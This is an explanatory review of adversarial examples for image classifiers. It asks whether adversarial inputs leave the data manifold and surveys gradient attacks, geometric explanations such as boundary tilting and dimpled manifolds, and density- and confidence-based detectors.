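# Density-based and confidence-based detection of adversarial examples: do adversarial inputs leave the data manifold?

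## What is an adversarial example, and what does it mean to leave the data manifold?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, while a person would still give the right one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* after finding that barely visible changes could make image classifiers mislabel every picture they tried. Some researchers have since tried to make classifiers harder to fool. Others leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs before anyone acts on the classifier's answer.

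Many of these detectors assume that natural data fill only a thin region of the space of possible inputs and that adversarial examples fall outside it. If so, a low density of training data around an input, or low confidence in the model's answer, should indicate an attack. Whether the assumption holds depends heavily on what "outside" means, and researchers have used the word in at least three different senses.

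### From pixels to a label

Most of the experiments use image classifiers, which take an image as a list of numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness), with one number per pixel for grey images and three for colour. Two small datasets appear throughout the literature. MNIST holds 70,000 handwritten digits of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so each digit is a point in 784 dimensions. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes, at 32 by 32 pixels, so each picture is a point in 3,072 dimensions.

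A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. The activations of the last hidden layer are the image's features, and the space they live in is the feature space. A final layer converts the features into one raw score per class, the logits, written $Z(x)$ for an input $x$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

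The predicted label is the class with the largest probability, and that probability is the model's confidence. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 give the leading class a confidence of about 94%. Logits of 105, 102 and 101 give the same confidence, because only the gaps between logits matter. The formula does not compare the input with the training data, so a high confidence does not by itself mean that the training data contained anything similar.

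Let $x$ be a clean input, meaning one that nobody has manipulated, that the network labels correctly. An adversarial example is a nearby input $x'$ that the network labels differently. The attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong class in advance and untargeted if any wrong class will do. Nearness is a proxy for the human judgement in the definition, on the assumption that a small enough change doesn't affect how a person would label the input.

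Researchers usually measure the size of the change, called the distortion, in one of two ways. L2 distortion is the Euclidean length of the change, and L-infinity distortion is the largest change to any single pixel. L0 distortion, the number of changed pixels, is less common. L2 and L-infinity can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. For example, shifting every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an L-infinity distortion of 0.1 and an L2 distortion of 2.8, whereas flipping one pixel from black to white gives 1 on both. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly. A given length also doesn't mean the same thing on every dataset. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that adversarial changes have to be much longer on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

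Whether a change to an image fools a network depends far more on the change's direction than on its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits. This made the digits hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

### The attacks

Nearly all the adversarial examples in detection experiments come from a handful of attacks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the one that needs the least computation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction. With ε at 0.1 on preprocessed CIFAR-10 images, one of their networks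 mislabelled 87% of the altered images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

FGSM takes a single step, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that it underestimates how vulnerable a network is in the worst case. The basic iterative method (BIM), from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), takes many small steps and clips the image after each one so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds random starting points within the same limit. In one experiment, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) ran it from 100,000 starting points per image. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual for a widely known library of attack code, reports that PGD's inventors consider BIM essentially the same procedure. *Adversarial Robustness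 of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few pixels a lot. It ranks pixels by how strongly each would raise the score of the target class and lower the others, then changes the highest-ranked ones until the model predicts the target class. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) report that the attack succeeded 97% of the time on MNIST while changing about 4% of the pixels on average.

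The Carlini-Wagner attack needs a closer look, because one of its settings decides many of the later results. In its L2 form it searches for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $t$ is the target class and $c$ balances the two terms. The left-hand term keeps the distortion small. The right-hand term falls as the target's logit pulls ahead of its nearest rival, and stops falling once the lead reaches κ, the margin setting. With κ at zero the attack gains nothing by going past a tie. The result is a low-confidence adversarial example, which sits almost on the decision boundary (the surface where the predicted label changes), with two classes sharing the top probability. Raising κ gives a high-confidence adversarial example, pushed well past the boundary at the price of more distortion. It doesn't take much: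 in a ten-class problem, a lead of 5 already guarantees the wrong class a confidence of 94%. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, rated this attack and PGD the most effective of those that use the network's gradients.

### The data manifold

A 28 by 28 grid filled with random grey values will almost never look like a digit. Digits vary in limited ways, such as slant, stroke thickness and the size of a loop. The manifold assumption is that natural data in general, like digits, lie on or near a surface, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

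MNIST digits sit in the centre of the frame, so the border pixels stay free of ink and carry almost no information, as *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out. If a corner pixel is black in every image, all the data lie in the flat slice of the space where that coordinate equals zero. Changing that pixel to a faint grey of 0.2 moves the image 0.2 away from the slice and further from every digit in the dataset, whatever its class. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, make this point about any change perpendicular to the data. They find it especially undesirable for such a change to alter a network's answer, since it brings the input no nearer to examples of another class. Making the digit's strokes a little thicker, by contrast, moves the image along the manifold.

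Estimates of the manifold's dimension vary, but all are far below the 784 dimensions of MNIST images and the 3,072 of CIFAR-10 images. Melamed and colleagues fitted flat subspaces to whole datasets and captured 90% of the variance with 86 dimensions for MNIST and 98 for CIFAR-10. A curved surface can have fewer dimensions than the flat space needed to hold it, and Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, estimated the number of independent directions in which the data vary locally. Their three methods gave between 13 and 38 for MNIST and between 9 and 32 for CIFAR-10. Two of the methods gave a much higher figure for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST, and the third gave a much lower one. These results support the view that the data lie near a low-dimensional surface, but no one has located that surface precisely.

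An off-manifold adversarial example leaves this surface. Haldar and colleagues show an MNIST digit 5 that a network classifies as a 3 after small changes to the background pixels, though it still clearly looks like a 5. An on-manifold adversarial example stays on the surface, but the literature uses this term loosely. Haldar and colleagues reserve "on-manifold" for changes that a person would notice and that tend to mislead the person too. If the changes really turn a 5 into a 3, then "3" is the correct classification, and the image is not an adversarial example as defined above. The interesting case is an image that stays on the manifold and keeps its true label but is still misclassified.

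The data manifold is also easy to confuse with two other sets. The first is the region that the training data cover. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, describe a manifold of all natural images, of which any single dataset occupies only a part. A photograph of something outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes is on that manifold but outside the region that the CIFAR-10 training data cover. The second is a network's perceptual manifold, which *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines as all inputs that the network assigns to a class with confidence above 0.9. This set depends on the network and may include many images that look like nothing recognizable. An adversarial example misclassified with confidence 0.95 is by definition inside the wrong class's perceptual manifold, whether or not it is on the data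 manifold.

### Three ways to be out of place

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) assumed in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* that adversarial inputs do not lie on the data manifold. They then used kernel density estimation, a smoothed count of nearby points, to measure how densely training images of the predicted class surround an input in feature space. They chose feature space because they expected a network's deeper layers to straighten out surfaces that are tangled in pixel space. But moving from the data manifold to density in feature space conflates three claims.

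The pixel-space claim is that the input lies off the manifold of natural images. Whether this is true depends only on the image and the data, not on any classifier.

The feature-density claim is that the network maps the input to a region of feature space with few training features from any class. This could be true for one network and false for another trained on the same data.

The class-typicality claim is that the input's features are unusual for the class the model predicts. It is easier to satisfy than the feature-density claim, because an input with no training features nearby has none from the predicted class nearby either. But if an attack moves a 5 just over the boundary, so that the model classifies it as a 3, its features may still lie in a dense region, close to those of ordinary 5s rather than 3s.

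The pixel-space claim can hold while both of the others fail. The MNIST network that Carlini and Wagner used in 2016 reduces 784 pixel values to 200 features, so very different images can share the same features. If an attacker found a faint speckle that gave a 5 exactly the features of some ordinary 3, the speckled 5 would be off the manifold in pixel space, since no natural digit has such a background. Yet every score computed from its features would be the same as for the ordinary 3. A real attack only has to bring the features as close to those of the training 3s as a typical clean 3's features are.

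Small distances in pixel space need not stay small in a network's feature space. Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that two images with no perceptible difference can correspond to completely different classes in a network's representation. Feinman and colleagues acknowledged that an adversarial input might land very near the training data of the wrong class, where a density score may not work well. When they followed a few MNIST digits through successive steps of BIM, the density under the true class fell while the density under the wrong class rose. They read this as movement towards the wrong class's manifold "but not onto" it. Whether a density score works depends on how close adversarial inputs get to that manifold, which a few digits under one attack can't establish.

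Clean inputs can be unusual too. A 7 written in a rare style has unusual features for a 7, so a detector that flags unusual features will tend to reject it even though nobody has tampered with it.

### Detectors, and the attackers they face

A detector computes a score for each input and rejects the input if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it rejects. (Malinin and Gales treat clean inputs as the positives, so their figures need converting.) A stricter threshold lowers both rates and a looser one raises both, so judging a detector requires both. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, took two detectors designed for other data, tested them on CIFAR-10, and found that catching 70% of adversarial images meant rejecting 40% of clean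 ones. If 100 inputs in 10,000 were adversarial, such a detector would reject 70 of them and 3,960 clean images.

Researchers use the AUC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. A detector can have a high AUC and still fail on some adversarial inputs. Suppose it ranks four fifths of them above every clean input, while the remaining fifth have the same distribution of scores as clean inputs. Its AUC is 90%, but it does no better than chance against an attacker who can produce the second kind at will.

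Any detection result depends on what the attacker knows. An unaware attacker doesn't know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. An informed attacker knows the detector, including its parameters, and looks for an input that both fools the classifier and gets an acceptable score from the detector, typically by adding the detector's score to the quantity that the attack minimises. Carlini and Wagner call these the zero-knowledge and perfect-knowledge adversaries. They also test an attacker who knows what kind of detector is in use but not its parameters. This attacker trains a substitute detector on similar data and hopes that inputs that beat the substitute will also beat the original.

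An "unaware" attacker doesn't know about the detector, but in most experiments has full access to the classifier's weights and can choose κ freely. Such an attacker might choose a high κ for reasons unrelated to detection: in 2016, Carlini and Wagner used high-confidence examples to transfer an attack from one network to another. Testing a detector only at κ = 0 therefore covers only inputs at the decision boundary and omits the higher-confidence inputs that even an unaware attacker might use.

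## Why would adversarial changes point off the manifold, and do measurements in pixel space agree?

An attacker searches for a small change that moves an image across the decision boundary, without reference to the data manifold. If adversarial examples leave the manifold anyway, the reason must be where training puts the boundary, and researchers have explained this in several ways since 2013.

### Low-probability pockets

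In the paper reporting their discovery, Szegedy and colleagues briefly described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. They compared them to the rational numbers, which can be found arbitrarily close to every real number, even though a real number picked at random is almost never rational.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into a classifier that labels irrational numbers by their sign and rational numbers by the opposite sign. It is almost never wrong on randomly drawn test numbers, but numbers it misclassifies lie arbitrarily close to every one of them. Tanay and Griffin then asked why a neural network would learn such a strange rule. The only explanation Szegedy and colleagues had suggested was that deep networks are highly non-linear.

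In the pocket picture, adversarial inputs are improbable but not necessarily off the manifold, and Szegedy and colleagues wrote of pockets "in the manifold". Their experiments support the claim that these pockets are hard to find by random sampling. Two of their MNIST networks made no errors under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which was larger than the adversarial changes that fooled them.

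However, random noise can miss a region even if the region is neither small nor isolated. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* reports a search around 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, the search found a very short adversarial change, then repeatedly looked for the shortest one at right angles to all those already found, until it had 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one direction to the next, and the boundary was usually close in the directions between them too. These results contradict the idea of isolated pockets. They also fit the noise results, because 50 directions out of 3,072 are so few that a random change points almost entirely elsewhere.

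### A tilted boundary

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the linearity of neural networks. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every pixel slightly, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the thousands of contributions add up to a large change in the score, which grows with the number of pixels.

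Tanay and Griffin objected that the score of the unaltered image also grows with the number of pixels, so the adversarial change in score stays the same relative to it. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap) on each version. Both had an error rate of 2.7%, and the adversarial changes were equally noticeable. They also built a dataset in which linear classifiers have no adversarial examples. Every image has random noise in its left half, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half, so an attacker can reach the boundary only by turning the right half grey, and a person would also see that image as halfway between the classes.

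Their own explanation starts from the fact that training and test data occupy only a thin surface in the input space. The decision boundary has to cross this surface in the right place to separate the classes, but away from the surface it can run anywhere without affecting accuracy. If the boundary tilts until it is almost parallel to the surface, every image is a short step from the boundary, and that step points away from the surface.

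Rotating a linear classifier's boundary towards a direction in which the data hardly vary changes very few labels, and none if the variance in that direction is exactly zero. In one example, the variance in the neglected direction is a millionth of that in the useful one, and rotating the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data. So you can tell almost nothing from test accuracy about how close the boundary lies to the data in directions off the manifold.

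### The mechanism in numbers

A small case shows how a boundary might come to lean. Suppose inputs have 3,001 coordinates, but the data use only the first. One class sits at +1, the other at −1, and the other 3,000 coordinates are always zero. A linear classifier computes the score

$$s(x) = w_0x_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{3000} w_i x_i$$

and predicts a class from its sign. Let training bring $w_0$ to 1, and let all the other weights start at 0.1. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the value of its coordinate in the training data. In the unused directions that value is zero, so these weights stay at 0.1 however long training lasts. They cause no mistakes on the data, since they only ever multiply zeros.

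They do move the boundary. A point's distance to a linear boundary is its score divided by the length of the weight vector, which here is

$$\|w\| = \sqrt{1^2 + 3000 \times 0.1^2} = \sqrt{31} \approx 5.57$$

A data point at +1 has a score of 1, so it lies 1/5.57, or about 0.18, from the boundary. If the weights on the unused directions were zero, the distance would be 1. The shortest perturbation to the boundary is parallel to the weight vector. It moves the point about 0.03 towards the other class and about 0.003 in each of the 3,000 unused directions, so 97% (30/31) of its squared length is off the line that holds the data.

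Weight decay, a standard training penalty that pulls every weight towards zero, would largely fix this classifier, because nothing in the data pulls the unused weights back up. If those weights shrank from 0.1 to 0.01, the boundary would be 0.88 away, and only 23% of the perturbation's squared length would be off the line. Tanay and Griffin found the same pattern in their support vector machines, where the strongest adversarial examples appeared with little regularisation, the general name for penalties such as weight decay.

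Something similar happens in the first layer of a neural network. Each training step changes a neuron's incoming weights by a weighted sum of training inputs. If all the inputs lie in a flat subspace, so does the sum, and the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting values. Melamed and colleagues proved in 2023 that two-layer networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, have adversarial examples perpendicular to the subspace when trained on such data.

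The manifold of natural images is curved, so the training images together span many more directions than the manifold has at any one point, and few weights go entirely untrained. But the images vary only slightly along some of these directions, and Tanay and Griffin's calculation suggests that such directions are enough to tilt the decision boundary strongly.

A network doesn't need structured data to be vulnerable. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proved that even certain untrained networks with random weights have adversarial examples. This fits the linear case reasonably well, since a trained network may still behave much like a random one in directions where training barely changed it.

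### Counting the directions

The toy classifier is fragile because it has so many unused directions. With 30 instead of 3,000, the boundary would be 0.88 away. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, based a general argument on the number of unused directions, which they call the codimension. It equals the dimension of the input space minus the dimension of the manifold. If the CIFAR-10 manifold has 20 dimensions, roughly the middle of the estimates by Haldar and colleagues, its codimension is 3,052.

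To withstand every change of length up to ε, a classifier has to classify every point within ε of the manifold correctly. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call this region a tube. The manifold may have only 20 dimensions, but the tube has all 3,072 dimensions of pixel space, and covering it takes far more examples.

Suppose the manifold is a flat square, ten units on a side, and that each training example guarantees the correct label within a distance of 1. A grid of 50 examples covers the square. For the tube of radius 1 around it, their theorem gives a minimum of

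$$n \geq \frac{100\,d}{2\pi}$$

examples, where $d$ is the dimension of the input space. In three dimensions the minimum is 48, so it asks for no more than the grid already supplies. In 3,072 dimensions it is about 48,900. Manifolds with more dimensions are much worse: for a flat 20-dimensional region just one unit on a side, the same theorem requires close to $10^{27}$ examples. A classifier could therefore get every natural image right and still be wrong in most of the tube. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that adversarial examples can exist even when a classifier labels the manifold perfectly.

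The theorem concerns the worst case, in which the classifier behaves arbitrarily wherever no training example constrains it. Real classifiers may do better. High codimension gives an attacker space to move off the manifold, but whether the boundary passes through that space depends on the learning method. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, can need exponentially fewer examples for the same protection. In the toy case, its boundary would lie halfway between +1 and −1, at right angles to the line and a distance of 1 from each point, however many unused directions there were.

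The argument also doesn't rule out adversarial examples on the manifold itself. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) found some on a synthetic dataset of two concentric spheres.

### The dimpled manifold

Unlike a linear classifier, which can only tilt its boundary, a deep network can bend it. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes an explanation of how it bends. In the paper's illustration, all natural images lie on a horizontal sheet halfway up a box, with red and blue examples arranged like the squares of a chessboard. When Shamir and colleagues trained a network on data like this, the boundary lay almost flat against the sheet, dipping slightly below the red examples and rising slightly above the blue ones, rather than forming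 the vertical walls one might expect between the squares.

They divide training into two phases. In the clinging phase, which usually takes only a few passes through the training data, the boundary moves towards the sheet. For instance, wherever the boundary runs well above the sheet, every red example underneath is on the wrong side and pulls it down, while the blue examples are already on the correct side and don't pull on it. In the slower dimpling phase, the boundary develops shallow dips and bumps that put each example on its correct side.

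Shallow dimples are easier to learn than walls, but they leave examples so close to the boundary that the score must change steeply in the vertical direction to give them high confidence. That steepness also explains why adversarial changes are so small, since a short vertical step is enough to flip the label. The network assigns the huge regions on either side of the boundary to one class or the other, although the images there look like neither. Under this model, an attacker who wants to get a cat classified as guacamole moves the image at right angles to the sheet rather than towards the guacamole pictures, so the change looks like faint noise and not like anything green.

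In two and three dimensions, Shamir and colleagues could plot the boundary during training, and the plots show both phases. On CIFAR-10 they could only track the average distance from the test images to the boundary of a ResNet50, a 50-layer image network. This distance fell rapidly in the first few passes and then fluctuated without falling further. That matches the model's prediction, but the distance was small to begin with, and measurements at test images can't establish that the boundary follows the sheet between them.

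In a separate experiment that tests direction more directly, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. The reconstructions form a surface, and the experiment split PGD changes into a part along this surface and a part perpendicular to it. In the examples they show, the perpendicular part alone almost flipped the label, while the part along the surface barely changed the logits. Yet only the part along the surface was interpretable to a person. When the attack turned an 8 into a 2, that part darkened the strokes that close the 8's two loops. They also found that an attack restricted to moving perpendicular to the surface needed slightly more distortion than an unrestricted one, while an attack restricted to moving along the surface needed much more.

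These results come from ordinary networks. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels, should change them. According to Shamir and colleagues, it deepens the dimples, so the perpendicular route gets longer and the shortest change has a larger component along the manifold. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) had already conjectured that adversarial training removes the tilt. It also reports that training against a stronger attack reduced the distance between adversarial examples and their nearest points on the manifold. How far an adversarial input lies from the manifold therefore depends partly on the classifier, and a detector calibrated on an ordinary network may have a weaker signal to use on an adversarially trained one.

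### Measured distances

Measuring how far an adversarial example lies from the manifold requires knowing where the manifold is. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) therefore built a dataset, FONTS, whose manifold they knew. A program makes each image by taking a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 fonts and shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating it by random amounts. The manifold is the set of all images the program can produce.

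They attacked 1,000 test images with a form of PGD that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 and stopped as soon as the label flipped. Then they searched for the closest image that the program could have generated, holding the font and the letter fixed and adjusting only the transformation. For 4,377 adversarial examples (they attacked several networks), the closest image was almost always the original test image. The distance to the manifold was therefore nearly the same as the length of the perturbation,

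$$\|x' - \pi(x')\|_2 \approx \|x' - x\|_2$$

where $\pi(x')$ is the point on the manifold closest to the adversarial example $x'$. The attack had left the manifold at almost a right angle.

They repeated the measurement on EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST whose true manifold is unknown. As a local approximation of the manifold, they used the flat subspace through each test image's 50 nearest neighbours in the dataset, which they admit is crude. For 3,837 adversarial examples, the distance to this subspace again nearly matched the length of the perturbation. These examples lay clearly further from the subspace than 667 examples that an attack had built to stay on an approximate manifold.

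Stutz and colleagues also claim that ordinary adversarial examples have zero probability under the data distribution. This is almost true by definition for handwritten characters on a perfectly constant background. Photographs have no constant pixels of this kind, so whether a generative model assigns adversarial photographs a low likelihood has to be tested separately.

The boundary measurements in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* allow an indirect estimate of how much adversarial changes to CIFAR-10 photographs point off the manifold. The paper reports 50 directions, all at right angles to one another. If the manifold near an image has about 20 dimensions, at most 20 such directions can lie along it. So on average, at least 60% of the squared length of the 50 changes must point off the manifold, wherever the manifold lies. The shortest change could still be an exception,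 because this is an average over all 50.

### Random noise leaves the manifold too

*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and reported that adversarial examples commonly occur in low-density regions. But almost all other points close to a natural image also lie in low-density regions.

If an image on a flat surface is changed at random, the share of the change's squared length that runs along the surface is, on average, the surface's dimension divided by that of the space. For a 20-dimensional surface in a 3,072-dimensional space, that share is 20/3,072, or 0.7%, so the altered image's distance from the surface is 99.7% of the length of the change. Shamir and colleagues also observe in an appendix that random noise is mostly perpendicular to the manifold, because most input dimensions leave it.

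This limits what we can conclude from the measurements by Stutz and colleagues. On EMNIST their surface has at most 50 dimensions out of 784, so random noise would move an image away from it by about 97% of the noise's length, which also counts as nearly equal. On FONTS the search adjusted fewer than ten numbers, so the figure for noise would be above 99%. The plotted results compare ordinary adversarial examples with on-manifold ones, but include no random noise of the same length. The measurements rule out that ordinary attacks run mainly along the manifold, but we can't tell from them whether such attacks leave it any more directly than an arbitrary change does.

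In the toy case, 97% of the adversarial change's squared length is off the line, compared with 99.97% for random noise. Noise of the same length as the adversarial change, 0.18, typically moves the classifier's score by only about 0.02, while flipping the label takes a change of 1. Noise would have to be roughly 50 times as long to flip the label regularly. A detector that measured distance from the line would therefore rate harmless noise as slightly more suspicious than an attack of equal length.

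In the MNIST experiment, too, the harmless noise probably moved the digits further from the manifold than the adversarial changes did. Adversarial changes differ from noise in that they line up with the directions in which the network's output changes fastest, and distance from the manifold doesn't measure this alignment.

A detector based on distance in pixel space might still work, if clean inputs were so clean that any disturbance at all stood out. Scanned digits on a blank background come close. With photographs the difficulty is that clean images lie near the manifold rather than exactly on it, because of camera noise, compression and detail that no low-dimensional surface captures. Suppose clean images typically lie 0.5 from the best available surface and an attack adds a change of length 0.2, perpendicular both to the surface and to the existing offset. The distance grows to

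$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.54$$

If the distances of clean images vary by more than that 8%, the detector will miss many attacks or reject many clean images. The geometric arguments explain why adversarial inputs leave the manifold, but detection also requires the departure to be large compared with the ordinary scatter of clean data.

### Predictive patterns and crowded features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial changes contain patterns that help to predict the target class in natural images, even though people don't notice them. All the accounts so far instead treat an adversarial change as moving the input into a region where the network's answers are meaningless.

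Shamir and colleagues describe a simplified, two-class version of the central experiment. A network is first trained on pictures of cats and guacamole. Every training picture is then altered so that this network assigns it to the other class, and the picture is given that wrong label. A fresh network is trained only on the altered pictures, so it never sees anything that looks like a cat with the label "cat". It still labels a significant fraction of the cats correctly in ordinary test pictures. According to the predictive-pattern account, the fresh network learned real cat patterns that the attack had added to the guacamole pictures.

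The dimpled-manifold model offers a geometric explanation of the same result. Suppose the first network's boundary runs a small distance ε below the cats and ε above the guacamole pictures, and the network labels everything above the boundary "cat". The attack pushes each cat down by 2ε and each guacamole picture up by 2ε. The fresh network has to place its boundary above the lowered cats, now labeled "guacamole", and below the raised guacamole pictures, now labeled "cat". If it again leaves a gap of ε, its boundary ends up where the first network's was, ε below the original cats and ε above the original guacamole pictures, so it classifies ordinary pictures correctly.

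Shamir and colleagues say that their explanation need not contradict the other explanation, and suggest that the "features" people overlook may be the off-manifold directions. But their version rests on a schematic drawing, and it assumes that two separately trained networks leave similar gaps and that the second network's dimples also fall in the right places around test pictures that neither network trained on.

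They also concede that they can't explain why adversarial examples often fool other networks. Szegedy and colleagues had found that one of their two MNIST networks misclassified 20.3% of the adversarial digits made for the other, but none of the digits with larger random noise added. Such transfer is easier to understand if networks trained on similar data learn the same predictive patterns.

The disagreement matters for detection. If adversarial changes merely cross a nearby decision boundary, the network's features for the altered input need not resemble those of natural members of the target class. But if the changes add patterns that natural members share, those features may look ordinary for the predicted class.

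*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition inside the network. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. The features then can't all have perpendicular directions, so activating one also slightly activates others. Normally few features are active at once and this leakage is harmless, but an attacker can activate many at the same time. If 50 features each leak a tenth of their activation into a target feature, raising each of them by 0.2 raises the target by 1.

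To test this, Gorton and Lewis trained small models that had to represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. Making the features rarer in the training data increased superposition and made the models more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability in the middle of the range. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and only indirectly. A sparse autoencoder, a tool for separating overlapping features, reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They don't claim that superposition is the only cause of adversarial vulnerability.

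Their account does not predict how far adversarial inputs lie from the data manifold in pixel space. But in the small models without adversarial training, clean inputs activated few features with little interference between them, while adversarial inputs activated many interfering features at once. If this also happens in full-sized networks, a detector that reads a network's internal activations might pick it up even where pixel distances are uninformative.

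## Can an adversarial example stay on the manifold?

Ordinary attacks move images almost straight off the manifold, but random noise does too, so this is weak evidence that an attacker has to leave it. To test this directly, researchers can search for adversarial examples only on the manifold, but they need a dataset whose manifold they know exactly.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues built such a dataset from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Every data point lies on one of the spheres, and the classifier has to tell which. The manifold consists of exactly the points at a distance of 1 or 1.3 from the centre, and this distance also determines the true label.

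They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points. It made no mistakes on 20 million new points, so its error rate was probably below 1 in 10 million. Then they ran a version of PGD that returns the point to its original sphere after every step, so every point it visited could have come from the data distribution and had the same true label as the starting point.

The search still found errors, and they were close to most points. The nearest error was on average 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When the dimension was reduced to 100, the average distance to an error rose to about 0.7. With fewer dimensions, the search found no errors, although that doesn't prove there were none.

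### Almost never wrong, but wrong nearby

A simpler network shows how this can happen. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid: after a rotation of the axes, it computes

$$\alpha_1 z_1^2 + \alpha_2 z_2^2 + \dots + \alpha_{500} z_{500}^2$$

and predicts the outer sphere if the sum exceeds 1. It is right everywhere only if every weight $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2$, or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, well over half of the weights were outside this range, yet the network made no mistakes on 20 million test points.

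Suppose half of the weights are 1.2 and the other half 0.4, so every weight is wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group of coordinates, so its sum is about 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, which is correctly below 1. The network errs only if at least three quarters of the squared length is in the first group. In 500 dimensions that practically never happens by chance, because the share typically differs from one half by only about 0.03. But an attacker can reach that share with a step of length 0.26, by slightly enlarging every coordinate in the first group and slightly shrinking every coordinate in the second.

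Such errors are avoidable in principle. When trained on new points throughout, the same network learned 500 correct weights and had no adversarial examples on either sphere. But when Gilmer and colleagues started a network from correct weights and trained it further, errors appeared within 1,000 steps. Training reduces the average loss, which errors this rare hardly affect.

### How the error rate limits the distance

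Gilmer and colleagues also proved a theorem that applies to any classifier of the spheres, whatever its architecture. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong, $n$ the number of dimensions, and $d$ the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error. Then, approximately,

$$d \leq \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the top share μ of a normal distribution begins. For a fixed error rate, the distance is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 1% error in 500 dimensions, it is at most 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10.

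The proof relies on isoperimetry, the study of which shapes have the smallest boundary for their size. In the plane that shape is a circle, and on a sphere it is a round cap, like the ice around a pole. If a classifier has to get 1% of the sphere wrong, gathering all its errors in one cap maximizes the average distance from points on the sphere to the nearest error.

On a unit sphere in three dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface begins at a height of 0.98 above the equator and is almost 1.3 away from any point on the equator. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, at a typical height of only $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045. A cap covering 1% of the surface then begins at a height of 0.10, so errors that cover 1% of the sphere are close to a typical point even when they are arranged to be as far away as possible.

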